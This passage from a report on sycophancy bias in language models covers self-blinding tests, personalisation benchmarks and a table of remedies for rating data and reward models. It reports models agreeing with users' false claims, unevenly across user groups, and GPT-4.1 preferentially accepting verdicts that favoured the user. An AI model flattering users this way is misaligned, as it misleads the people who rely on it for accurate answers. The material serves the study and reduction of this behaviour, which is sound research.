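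The researchers then tried self-blinding. They showed each model the verdict of a second copy of itself, which had read the same dispute with random letters in place of "my side" and "their side". Qwen accepted this verdict 85% of the time and GPT-4.1 79%, and the bias was much lower than with instructions alone. But GPT-4.1 accepted 83% of verdicts that favoured the user and only 76% of those that did not, so some bias remained. A developer could avoid this selective acceptance by sending the blinded copy's answer straight to the user.

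Self-blinding adds computing time and delay, and removing every cue is difficult. In a related test on race and gender, the models wrote their own blinded prompts. Gendered pronouns remained in 18% to 33% of GPT-4.1's prompts and 65% to 78% of Qwen's, depending on the instruction. Dialect would be even harder to remove without changing the meaning.

Newer models may be better at following instructions about personal information. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would keep stored preferences, such as a liking for jokes, out of formal letters. An instruction to use only suitable preferences cut misuse from 40.95% to 21.52% for GPT-5.2 and from 86.48% to 12.80% for Gemini 3 Pro, with little loss of appropriate use. These preferences concerned style, so the result is weak evidence about agreement with false claims. Researchers also suggest, in MIT EECS's *Personalization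 features can make LLMs more agreeable*, that users could control personalisation themselves, but people who enjoy agreement have little reason to limit it.

Withholding a cue about the user from the model does harm when the cue changes the right answer. Suppose a user says that taking ibuprofen every day for knee pain is safe. The drug is more likely to cause stomach bleeding in older people and in people who take blood thinners, so a 68-year-old on a blood thinner needs a firmer correction than a healthy 30-year-old. A model that sees only the claim may reassure the first too much or alarm the second unnecessarily. Christian and Mazor acknowledge that fairness sometimes requires awareness of such cues. A sensible test is whether an expert would change the answer because of the cue. In this example, an expert would do so for age and medication but not for politics or a career in graphic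 design.

### Choosing a remedy

The right remedy depends on what the data check, the reward-model audit and the retraining test find.

| Finding | Try first | Unlikely to be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Raters favour agreement when they share the user's belief | Fact-checking aids, or a balanced pool with independent labelling | One penalty for everyone |
| All raters are more lenient towards one kind of user | Hide the user cue from raters and ask about accuracy first | Changing the mix of raters |
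| Raters treat users equally, but the reward tilt depends on the cue | Add prompts from rarer users and balance true and false claims for each cue | Recruiting different raters |
| Reversing the mix of raters reverses the gap | Balance the pool or weight the groups | The smallest penalty for each prompt, which can leave a gap |
| The gap stays the same whoever the raters are | Consistency training, or withholding irrelevant cues | Recruiting different raters |
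| The data show no preference for agreement, but training increases it | Use answer-writing models that are equally sycophantic | Filtering examples |
| The gap appears only when the model sees a stored profile | Leave irrelevant profile details out of factual questions | Collecting new ratings |

A developer who needs a quick fix can use an agreement penalty while collecting better ratings, then repeat the audit and the test of the finished model.

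Equal agreement rates alone are a poor target, because a model can achieve them by being equally sycophantic to all users. In the toy model, author-coupled labelling, training for the worst-off group and personalised rewards all close the agreement gap, but they also raise agreement with N users' false claims. A model that contradicted everyone, including users who were right, would also have equal agreement rates.

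Requiring equal agreement rates can make one group worse off without helping the other. With the smallest penalty for each prompt, the model agrees with 30% of M users' false claims and 23.7% of N users'. Adding equal group weights closes that gap only by raising the rate for N users to 30%.

A better approach is to set a maximum rate of unwarranted agreement for every kind of user, then choose the remedy that stays within it and leaves the smallest gap between groups. This approach should also include a check that the model still agrees with true claims. If the maximum were 25%, the policy with 30% agreement for both groups would fail even though it has no gap. The larger penalty for M users would pass because both groups would be at 23.7%.
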